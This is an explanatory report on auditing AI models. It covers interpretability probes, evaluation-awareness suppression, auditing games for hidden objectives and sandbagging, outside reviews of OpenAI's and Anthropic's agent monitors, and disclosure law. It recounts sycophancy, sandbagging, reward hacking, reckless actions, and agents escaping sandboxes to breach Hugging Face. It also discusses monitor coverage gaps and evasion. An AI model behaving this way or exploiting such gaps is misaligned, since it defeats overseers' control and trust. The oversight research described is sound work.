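A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. To remove the concept instead, they scale v to length 1, call the result u, and subtract the part of h that lies along it:

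h′ = h − (h · u)u.

If a layer had only two numbers, u might be (0.6, 0.8) and h might be (2, 1). The part of h along u is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so h′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has no part along u. The calculation is the same for real layers, which contain thousands of numbers.

Removing a probe's direction from the model's internal activity can expose a misleading probe. If all the dishonest training examples happened to involve money, the probe might detect talk of money instead of dishonesty, and removing its direction would leave the model as dishonest as before. If the model's honesty does change, researchers still have to compare the result with the effect of a random change of the same size, because any large disturbance can make a model behave oddly.

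Even when an intervention changes a model's output, the change can be hard to interpret. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) steered models with known faults towards honesty. The steered models often produced false confessions, describing kinds of misalignment that they did not have.

Part of the difficulty is superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has numbers in a layer, so the patterns for different concepts overlap and changing one disturbs others. Researchers train a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate them. It learns a large dictionary of features and approximates each list h as a sum of only a few of them. Researchers then work out what each feature means from the text that activates it. They also train language models, called activation oracles, to answer questions in plain English about another model's activity.

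These methods can answer the question that the billing agent's commands left open. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity during those actions indicated awareness that they were transgressive. If the billing agent showed the same pattern, rewriting its instructions would probably not be enough.

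### Suppressing a model's awareness of a test

Anthropic has applied this kind of intervention to evaluation awareness. When assessing Claude Opus 4.6, it inhibited the model's internal representations linked to awareness of being tested, then reran its automated behaviour audits. According to the system card, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful operator instructions. Results on other evaluations changed little.

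Anthropic offered two explanations. The model may behave better when it recognises a test, so real users would get a slightly less careful model. Or suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the same suspicion would protect real conversations. thezvi thinks this should be easy to test. A company could check whether genuine attempts at misuse activate the same representations. If they didn't, the second explanation would be wrong.

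The intervention may also have been incomplete. According to thezvi, it made the model write about being tested less often but had much less effect on awareness that the model did not put into words. Removing that awareness entirely might therefore increase misbehaviour by more than the modest amount observed.

Later Claude models show more awareness of being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal activity largely distinguishes evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. For Mythos 5.2, an AI investigator with interpretability tools examined each audit transcript, and a judge scored how much awareness of a test had shaped the model's behaviour. The judge linked awareness to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5,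 as cheema reports.

Those percentages come from a judge's reading of internal activity, which is weaker evidence of cause than suppressing the awareness and measuring what changes. A small behavioural experiment suggests that the effect may no longer be modest. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that adding one sentence about a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating in a single test environment from 34 to 7 per cent. Fable 5.2 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2. The author calls the work very tentative, but it makes a new suppression experiment on this model more urgent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

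### Can investigators find a fault that somebody planted?

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden fault and another team, which doesn't know the fault, investigates.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model they had trained to exploit its reward system and conceal that objective. Three of four teams found the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. The agent that succeeded in 42 per cent of attempts in the 2025 study of auditing agents was investigating the same model. The human teams did well, but every model in their game had a hidden objective, so the result doesn't show how often they would have reported one in a harmless model.

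The UK AI Security Institute also tested this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging is when a model conceals its true abilities during an evaluation. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, and three were benign but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators. A blue team then had 160 hours to investigate the models using transcripts, prompts and activation probes. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly accusing all three benign ones. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

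The investigators could not identify the sandbagging models from transcripts, because the red team had trained those models to imitate a weaker model's genuine mistakes. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks, but they also reacted to the benign models' odd habits. This left the investigators with contradictory evidence and no good way to tell which evidence to trust.

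In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. One correct demonstration of a task was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbagging models. But the training sometimes improved benign models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging, and the blue team still classified only two of the five models correctly. A company can still train a model on a demonstration, measure its full ability and choose safeguards to match, without knowing whether it had underperformed deliberately. Taylor and colleagues recommend this approach for now.

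AuditBench replaces the human investigators with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the game many times. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or secretly favouring one country's interests. Each behaviour appears in four models that acquired it in different ways. The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates a model and then makes ten guesses about its planted behaviour. It succeeds if any of them is right.

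| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that wrote varied passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that got the target to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| A helper model that supplied the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, another auditor agent | 30.9% |
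| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The most effective tools did not examine the models' internals. Tools that did raised the agent's average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training against confessing, these tools made the agent slightly less successful.

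The agent sometimes had useful evidence but failed to use it. One model wrote code that passed tests by hard-coding the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. In another case, the same tool showed features related to AI regulation, and the agent identified a hidden bias against such regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. Two of the tools that used a helper model each raised this to 15. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may narrow the gap between what a tool shows and what the agent concludes.

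Overall success rates also don't show how well two tools complement each other. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the model that defers to users 17 times in 64 runs, compared with 41 times with Petri's summaries. It identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare 60 times with ordinary chat alone and 37 times with Petri's summaries. If the runs are independent, two audits with ordinary chat would find the deferential model 46 per cent of the time, but one audit of each kind would find it 74 per cent of the time and the animal welfare behaviour 97 per cent. A company might therefore be right to use Petri's summaries even though they lower the average success rate.

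### How far do planted faults resemble natural ones?

When testers plant a fault in a model, they know what an auditing tool should find, which is never true in an audit of a real model. If the tool misses the fault, this proves it can miss faults of that kind. Planted faults also allow a fair comparison between two tools. However, a company can't assume a tool will find the same share of faults that arose by accident, since that share could be higher or lower.

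Some planted faults probably make these tests too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each model narrowly on one behaviour, and they cite evidence that such training alters a small and recognisable part of a model's internal activity. A fault that developed gradually over months of varied training might leave no such trace. The password-locked models in the sandbagging game may also have been easier to restore than a model that underperforms without having been deliberately trained to.

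Other planted faults may be unrealistically hard to detect. Taylor and colleagues note that their red team trained the models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it and their chains of thought showed no sign of it. A model that decided on its own to underperform might have to reason about it in writing, but it might also resist attempts to restore its performance. The researchers don't estimate detection rates because they had so few models and only one team of investigators.

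AuditBench shows how much audit results depend on the way a behaviour is planted in a model. Across all the tools, the agent averaged 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. A company that reported only the first figure would badly overstate how well its audit worked.

### Is interpretability the best hope of catching a deceptive model?

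A capable deceptive model could tell its developers whatever they wanted to hear, but faking its internal processing seems much harder, which is a reason to look inside it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that outside testing finds ways around a model's safeguards only one at a time, by trying them. If researchers could see inside the model, they might block all of these workarounds systematically and establish what dangerous knowledge it holds.

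Neel Nanda rejects the conclusion in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), though he used to believe the argument. Nanda leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. He accepts that tests of outward behaviour have deep flaws, but objects that people hold them to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. Superposition and the errors in current tools prevent confident conclusions even when a model isn't trying to hide anything. Without a major breakthrough, he expects neither approach to be highly reliable for a system far more intelligent than people, where high reliability means something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He is less sure about what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

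The hardest part is proving that something is absent, because a researcher who finds no mechanism for deception may have missed it. One reply to *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another commenter answered that explanations so far cover only tiny parts of models, and account for no more than about 20 to 50 per cent of even those. A more modest proposal was that interpretability need only show whether deception is rising or falling from one model to the next. That would be easier, but it assumes that the measurement works equally well on each model.

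Nanda still values interpretability as one part of a portfolio, because it can supply a signal whose errors differ from those of other checks. His later *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that his team has stopped pursuing a complete understanding of models in favour of methods it can test on practical problems. It cites Anthropic's research on evaluation awareness, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. Nanda has also told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he became "a big convert to probes", which he considers boring but effective.

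The auditing results support the modest view. Internal tools helped investigators with some faults, misled them about others, and did not match the best outside methods in AuditBench. These tools could still catch cases that other checks miss, and Astra gives a reason for optimism about that. A probe can read a model's activity even when the model writes no reasoning for a chain-of-thought monitor to check.

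That could make interpretability more important than Nanda suggested in 2025, when he rated chain-of-thought monitoring as the easier gain. A researcher in AI control, the study of safeguards that work even when a model can't be trusted, agreed with most of Nanda's post and thought safety research put far too much emphasis on interpretability. But he would have given chain-of-thought monitoring less weight, relative to other control methods, than Nanda did. He thought it reasonably likely that the models most in need of control would reason in ways nobody could observe, and Astra's shorter reasoning is a small step in that direction. He also doubted that internal evidence alone would convince other people that a model was deceptive. A company that wanted to delay a release because of a probe's score would probably have to find an example of the model deceiving someone, and the score could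 at least help its investigators decide where to look first.

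## What do outside audits and public disclosure add?

A company that finds a fault in its own model also decides what to do about it and how much to tell anyone else. If the staff in the billing case found the copied customer records, they might conclude that one agent had behaved oddly once. A customer reading that conclusion couldn't tell whether the staff had searched three sessions or a thousand. Outside audits and public disclosure let people who have less to lose from bad news examine the evidence.

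Outsiders may want to know whether the model is safe, whether the safeguards work, or whether the company follows its own rules. A good answer to one question doesn't settle the others. A model might never misuse a password even though its monitor is broken. A company might promise to review every serious alert within an hour, take a week instead, and avoid harm only because the model behaved well. How much outsiders can learn depends on what the company lets them see.

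### What each kind of access can establish

| Access | Is the model safe? | Do the safeguards work? | Does the company follow its own rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released product and published documents | Testers can find faults in the version customers use | Testers can look for ways past the customer-facing filters | Readers can compare published promises with published results |
| Unreleased models, raw reasoning and internal activity | Testers can study behaviour without filters and look for concealed motives | Testers can try out any monitor the company supplies | Little more than with public access |
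| Staff, code and logs | Assessors can look for misbehaviour in real internal work | Assessors can measure what the monitors cover and whether alerts reach anyone | Assessors can compare decisions with written policy |

Before 2026, most companies that allowed outside testing gave testers access to models but not to staff, code or logs. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was similar. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without its usual safeguards), the model's raw chain of thought and written answers to a questionnaire (METR, 2026). METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text.

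Apollo Research tested the same model, Sol, for deception and sabotage. Its *Scheming research* reports no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers don't share) than the earlier models used for comparison. This result helps someone decide whether to replace an earlier model with Sol. It is less useful for judging whether either model is safe enough, and it doesn't cover OpenAI's monitors. Testing a model could not have revealed that OpenAI had left its misbehaviour monitors off during the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack.

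Publication terms matter as well as access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which reviews the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with METR's statement that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can't see the redacted material, but an outsider who has seen it vouches that its absence doesn't mislead them. METR and its co-investigators made a similar statement about their investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

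### Three weeks inside OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test the system that monitors its internal agents. The researchers wanted to know how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored, and whether an agent could in principle disable or evade the monitoring. METR says they found several novel vulnerabilities.

The two external researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and gave them devices that never left the building.

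According to CNA, the researchers estimated that only 75 to 94 per cent of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as powerful was eligible for monitoring. Making this estimate requires knowing how the company's systems connect and which work passes through them, which nobody could learn by testing a model.

The share of traffic that escapes monitoring ranges from a sixteenth to a quarter. If harmful steps are spread evenly across the traffic and the monitors detect 77 per cent of those they examine, as in the invented example of OpenAI's staged system, they would detect between 58 and 72 per cent of all harmful steps. But eligible traffic isn't always reviewed. If 10 per cent of it went unreviewed, as METR and Redwood thought possible for Codex, the monitors would detect between 52 and 65 per cent.

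OpenAI has told the two organisations that it patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. The organisations have not verified this. Checking would probably take much less time than the original search, because the researchers already know what to try, but they would need access again and would have to try variations on each attack.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, 72 days after the exercise ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and unlike in some earlier work, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions. Readers of the summary therefore have less assurance about what is missing than readers of METR's four-company report. METR and Redwood expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

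The delay also makes the findings harder to use. The researchers assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. A customer who read the summary in October learned about a system that had since changed. OpenAI could reasonably ask for time to fix the weaknesses before anyone published them, but the coverage estimate could perhaps have come out sooner, because it would have helped an attacker less than a description of the weaknesses.

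### The earlier exercise at Anthropic

METR had tried a similar exercise at Anthropic in the spring. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking part of the company's internal monitoring and security systems, with substantial access to systems and staff. He found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. METR (2026) concluded that none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6.

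Rein expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model, probably within days or weeks, but thought it much less likely to catch any particular one. Such monitoring, like OpenAI's random sample, can reveal repeated misbehaviour but gives little protection against a model that needs only one attack to succeed.

Much of the reassurance came from the models' lack of skill. Rein collected 32 ideas for subverting Anthropic's controls, 16 that a person had judged good and 16 judged bad, and asked models to tell them apart. The best model scored 59 per cent, or about 19 out of 32. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in five. A researcher who works on monitoring got about 90 per cent right, though on only 12 of the ideas.

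According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), Rein disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort while acting in place of a model. The monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes and brainstorming. METR therefore thought the same attacks would be very hard for models of the time, whose written planning a monitor could read.

That conclusion may not last. Rein wrote that a substantial part of his confidence rested on agents lacking information about how the monitoring worked. Several models have since succeeded Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's Astra can do longer tasks without writing out its reasoning. Auditors need to repeat an audit that relies on a model's weaknesses when a stronger model arrives, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

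Anthropic's exercise produced more public detail than OpenAI's. Rein wrote a 26-page report for Anthropic, and some METR staff received a redacted version. METR at first published only a short account, but in May it added several pages of findings, including Rein's estimates of what the monitors would miss. Critics could then argue with his reasoning, which they couldn't do if told only that he found vulnerabilities.

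Both exercises mainly tested safeguards. They could show where a company's monitoring worked differently from how the company believed it did, but none of the three researchers had the job of judging whether managers kept their promises.

### What OpenAI agreed in November

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 12 September with his own pledge of "employee-like access". In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems.

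| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six researchers for four months, with selected models, training records and approved staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a separate assessment of monitoring awaits agreement on scope |
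| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations after training | Six weeks on site, with selected models, documents and staff |
| Goodfire | Internal activity of models during training | Researchers use Goodfire's interpretability tools, mainly to help OpenAI's staff |

Apollo's terms are the best documented. Its researchers can examine relevant code and datasets, reinforcement learning records that include the models' reasoning and rewards, and intermediate versions of models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* explains that this access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because they make the company look bad.

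Apollo will publish two reports covering its methods, its conclusions and the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding OpenAI dislikes. Under the terms quoted by thezvi, Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. This arrangement is better than what METR and Redwood had in the summer. However, Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) points out that removing evidence could still stop others from checking how Apollo reached its conclusions.

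Conversations with staff come under stricter rules. OpenAI chooses which employees may speak to Apollo, though Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can publish the refusal. That gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate, because a string of refusals would look bad.

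Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks. The aim, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, is to find out how well OpenAI's evaluations capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking. According to thezvi, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a large omission because internal models may be the most capable and may run for months before customers see them.

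Goodfire's work looks less like an audit because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to debug training and improve the models. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi compares this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an offer Goodfire turned down. The work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public less independent evidence that they are safe.

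### Why is the access so limited?

OpenAI's main explanation is that there is no agreed way to run embedded assessments yet. A spokesperson told NPR that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time and share what it learns (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims.

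Security is a serious reason too. An assessor who could copy source code or a model's weights could do great damage, and so could a thief who broke into the assessor's laptop. A Reuters report carried by The Straits Times found that AI companies also worry about assessors taking trade secrets to rivals. OpenAI's protocols therefore cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, a secure on-site environment and a way to settle disputes.

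OpenAI also wants time to repair faults before assessors publish them. This is one of the principles for outside assessment it set out in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The principle is sound for a weakness that an attacker could use, but less so for a finding that the company ignored its own policy, since nobody can exploit that and customers might want to know at once.

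None of these reasons fully explains why OpenAI picks the employees. An assessor who must keep secrets can do so whether or not the company approved the engineer who shared them. At a hypothetical company, 3 of 30 engineers know that somebody switched off a monitor. An assessor who picks ten engineers at random has a 72 per cent chance of meeting at least one who knows, but will meet none of them if the company picks the ten and leaves those three out, even innocently.

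OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to talk to people who aren't on the list and can use a process to get statements about things they learn informally. But if an unapproved employee approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would discourage most people from reporting something their managers would rather keep quiet.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Staff often write more openly there than in documents meant for review. In the billing case, two engineers might well have complained in a chat about the shared password, which nobody would have recorded in a safety report.

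Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired raised the sharpest objections. Tomek Korbak, who had been the company's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access instead of being hired for a specific job. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni recalled seeing auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week. He asked colleagues why anyone was negotiating when Altman had already made a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

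The three are in a dispute with their former employer, so they may not be impartial. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it dismissed them for inappropriately sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, other employees may now hesitate to talk freely to an assessor.

On the main point, though, the published terms support the critics. In October, METR had said that when evaluating an unreleased model, it would ideally want the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's new assignment is narrower than that proposal. Employees also don't normally need the company's permission to speak to colleagues.

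Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, thought the METR assignment was extremely narrow but the four collaborations were reasonable if they lead to something broader. That seems right. METR can choose what to look for within the training run and may well find failures that OpenAI's own monitors missed. But the agreements mostly don't cover whether OpenAI follows its own rules. The closest they come is a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, that Transluce and OpenAI hope to hold in early 2027. It would examine how evaluation results inform decisions to release a model.

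### Has Anthropic done any better?

Altman was responding to a pledge by Anthropic, whose exercise with Rein in the spring showed that it was willing to let an outsider attack its systems. But the exercise took place six months before the pledge, lasted three weeks and covered only monitoring and security.

METR's list of its publications to 5 November shows three pieces of work on Anthropic after the September pledge: an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, and reviews of the misalignment and automated research parts of the company's August 2026 *Risk Report*. It shows no new embedded exercise at Anthropic. Another organisation may have started one, but in mid-November NPR still described Anthropic's programme only as something the company had said it would set up.

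A review of a risk report is still valuable because an outside expert can find a weak inference or a missing test, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6. But the reviewer mostly starts from evidence the company chose and organised, while an embedded assessor can look for evidence the company didn't know it had. On the public record so far, Anthropic has promised broader access than OpenAI, but OpenAI has published more definite arrangements.

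### What system cards and incident reports leave out

Most people will only ever see the documents a company publishes. System cards let them compare numbers and dispute claims. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra disclosed that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, even though disclosing this was not in the company's commercial interest. Outsiders used Anthropic's cards to track how often its models' choices were affected by awareness of being tested, then criticised the company for not measuring the effect properly.

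The developer still decides which outside findings to include in its system card. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". Readers can examine the published findings, but can't tell from the card how many, if any, were left out.

Disclosures can also leave out basic facts about training data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores developers on disclosure, gave OpenAI a point for identifying its web crawler and explaining how sites can block it. It gave no point for naming the largest public datasets used in training, because the company had not disclosed them. Without that information, outsiders struggle to tell whether a model does well on a public test because it can solve such problems or because it saw the answers in training.

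OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* offers a reasonable checklist for reading any test result. A report should identify the system tested, its tools and the software that ran it, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. Suppose a company reports in a model's card that the model failed to break into a well-defended network. That failure is weak evidence of safety if the testers gave the model two hours and no tools, but much stronger evidence if specialists worked with it for a month.

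Incident reports show how safeguards performed when something went wrong in real use. They can include the order of events, which alerts fired, and how long people took to respond, details that system cards normally omit. The company also can't easily leave out the main facts when an outside victim has its own records. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and outside investigators published separate accounts on the same day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, listed matters that OpenAI had still not disclosed.

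Companies can keep purely internal incidents quiet much more easily, so readers can't tell from the incidents they know about how many happened. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. OpenAI may dispute that count or description, and no court has ruled on the claim. But if the figure is roughly right, voluntary disclosure had given the public a very incomplete picture.

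### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them. Companies may redact material to protect trade secrets and security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

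The Act mainly lets a public official enforce a company's promises. It doesn't require the company to hire an auditor. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is OpenAI's framework under the California law, so failing to follow it could breach the Act as well as embarrass the company. Proving the failure would still take evidence from inside OpenAI, and the embedded assessors will mostly not be looking for that.

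New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later, on 1 January 2027. It also requires developers to publish their safety practices, and it gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident.

In the European Union, the AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Developers whose models pose systemic risks must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and report serious incidents to the authorities. Companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. OpenAI's framework also serves as the public summary of the safety plan it keeps under that code. Regulators therefore get more information than the public does, which protects secrets but leaves customers relying on regulators to be diligent.

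The White House Accord on Super Intelligence goes further on auditing than California's law, but nobody can enforce it. Donald Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitment under the Accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. thezvi finds that plausible, and notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

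The billing agent's copied records would probably not appear in any report to California under the Act. The Act's definition of a critical safety incident concerns death, injury and catastrophic risk, and does not cover a few customer records copied into the wrong project. Privacy law might require the company to tell the customers, if someone there noticed that the test data were real.

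## Which checks caught the failures of 2025 and 2026?

Seven cases came to light between April 2025 and October 2026 in which a model from OpenAI or Anthropic misbehaved, helped an attacker or proved unfit for release. The company's own monitoring or testing caught three, ChatGPT users caught one, and the victim of a break-in caught another. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, although outside researchers investigated the largest case.

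### April 2025: a flattering model passes its tests

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (quoted by lennxa), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

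Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, lists the checks OpenAI ran on the update: automated tests of ability, safety tests in high-risk areas, hands-on trials by experts, and an A/B test, which compares how small groups of real users respond to the old and new versions. These produced something like hundreds of signals, nearly all of them good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of its tests before deployment measured it.

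The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributes the fault to training that relied too much on short-term feedback, and mentions thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the signals used. The A/B test counted the same ratings. Training had made the model better at pleasing people for a moment, and the test then measured that momentary approval. The ratings were what engineers call a coupling factor, so the hundreds of signals provided far fewer independent checks.

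Users noticed within days and complained. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April as a temporary fix, and by 29 April it was returning to the previous version. According to OpenAI, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so many people were exposed even in four days.

Willison (2025), a software developer, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the experts. Franzen reports that OpenAI admitted this and promised to treat deception, unreliability, hallucination and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. But Interconnects points out that odd models are common during development and that relying on a feeling about one seems risky. A company that blocked every update its testers felt uneasy about would block many harmless ones. It could instead test for whatever made them uneasy. In this case, OpenAI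 would have asked the testers for examples and checked how often the model flattered people.

### September 2025: an espionage group deceives Claude

The next case was misuse by skilled attackers. The law firm Paul, Weiss summarises Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group persuaded Claude that it was working for a cybersecurity firm on defensive tests. The group then tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, with Claude carrying out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation without human help.

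Claude's training to refuse harmful requests was the check that failed. Security professionals routinely attack systems with the owner's permission, and their technical requests look much the same as those of attackers without it. A model that can't verify the permission has to rely on what the user claims.

Monitoring caught the espionage campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic says it detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, and it credits the investigation to its Threat Intelligence team, which looks into real cases of misuse. Monitoring is worth having as a second check because a false story told inside a conversation can change how a model interprets a request, but it has less effect on what investigators can see from outside, such as how much an account does and which systems it approaches.

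The group had already gone after about 30 targets, so monitoring limited the campaign but did not prevent it. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* adds that the company built new classifiers and started work on tools for earlier detection. The public learned of the campaign on 13 November, about two months after Anthropic noticed it. The 80 to 90 per cent figure comes from Anthropic itself.

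### July 2026: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, began as an OpenAI test of how well its models could attack vulnerable software, using an evaluation called ExploitGym. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop such activity to see the models' full ability, and its misalignment monitors weren't running either. Safety therefore depended mainly on the sandboxes, which were supposed to keep each agent off the internet and away from other agents.

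The agents got out through an internal server that supplied them with software packages. They found login details that other people had left exposed online, used them to get into Hugging Face, and expanded their access between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), they ran code on 41 of the platform's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. GPT-5.6 Sol did some of this, but an internal research model, which OpenAI describes as comparable in scale, did most of it.

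Faulty test tasks helped cause the failure. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks have never been solved by any model, and some of those are probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22 per cent of the evaluation but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents with a solvable task had much less reason to look for a way out.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the breach earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported when the technical report came out.

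| Date in 2026 | What staff or security tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know the board existed |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the tests didn't need to stop |
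| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package server, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the server and closed the known routes, then resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
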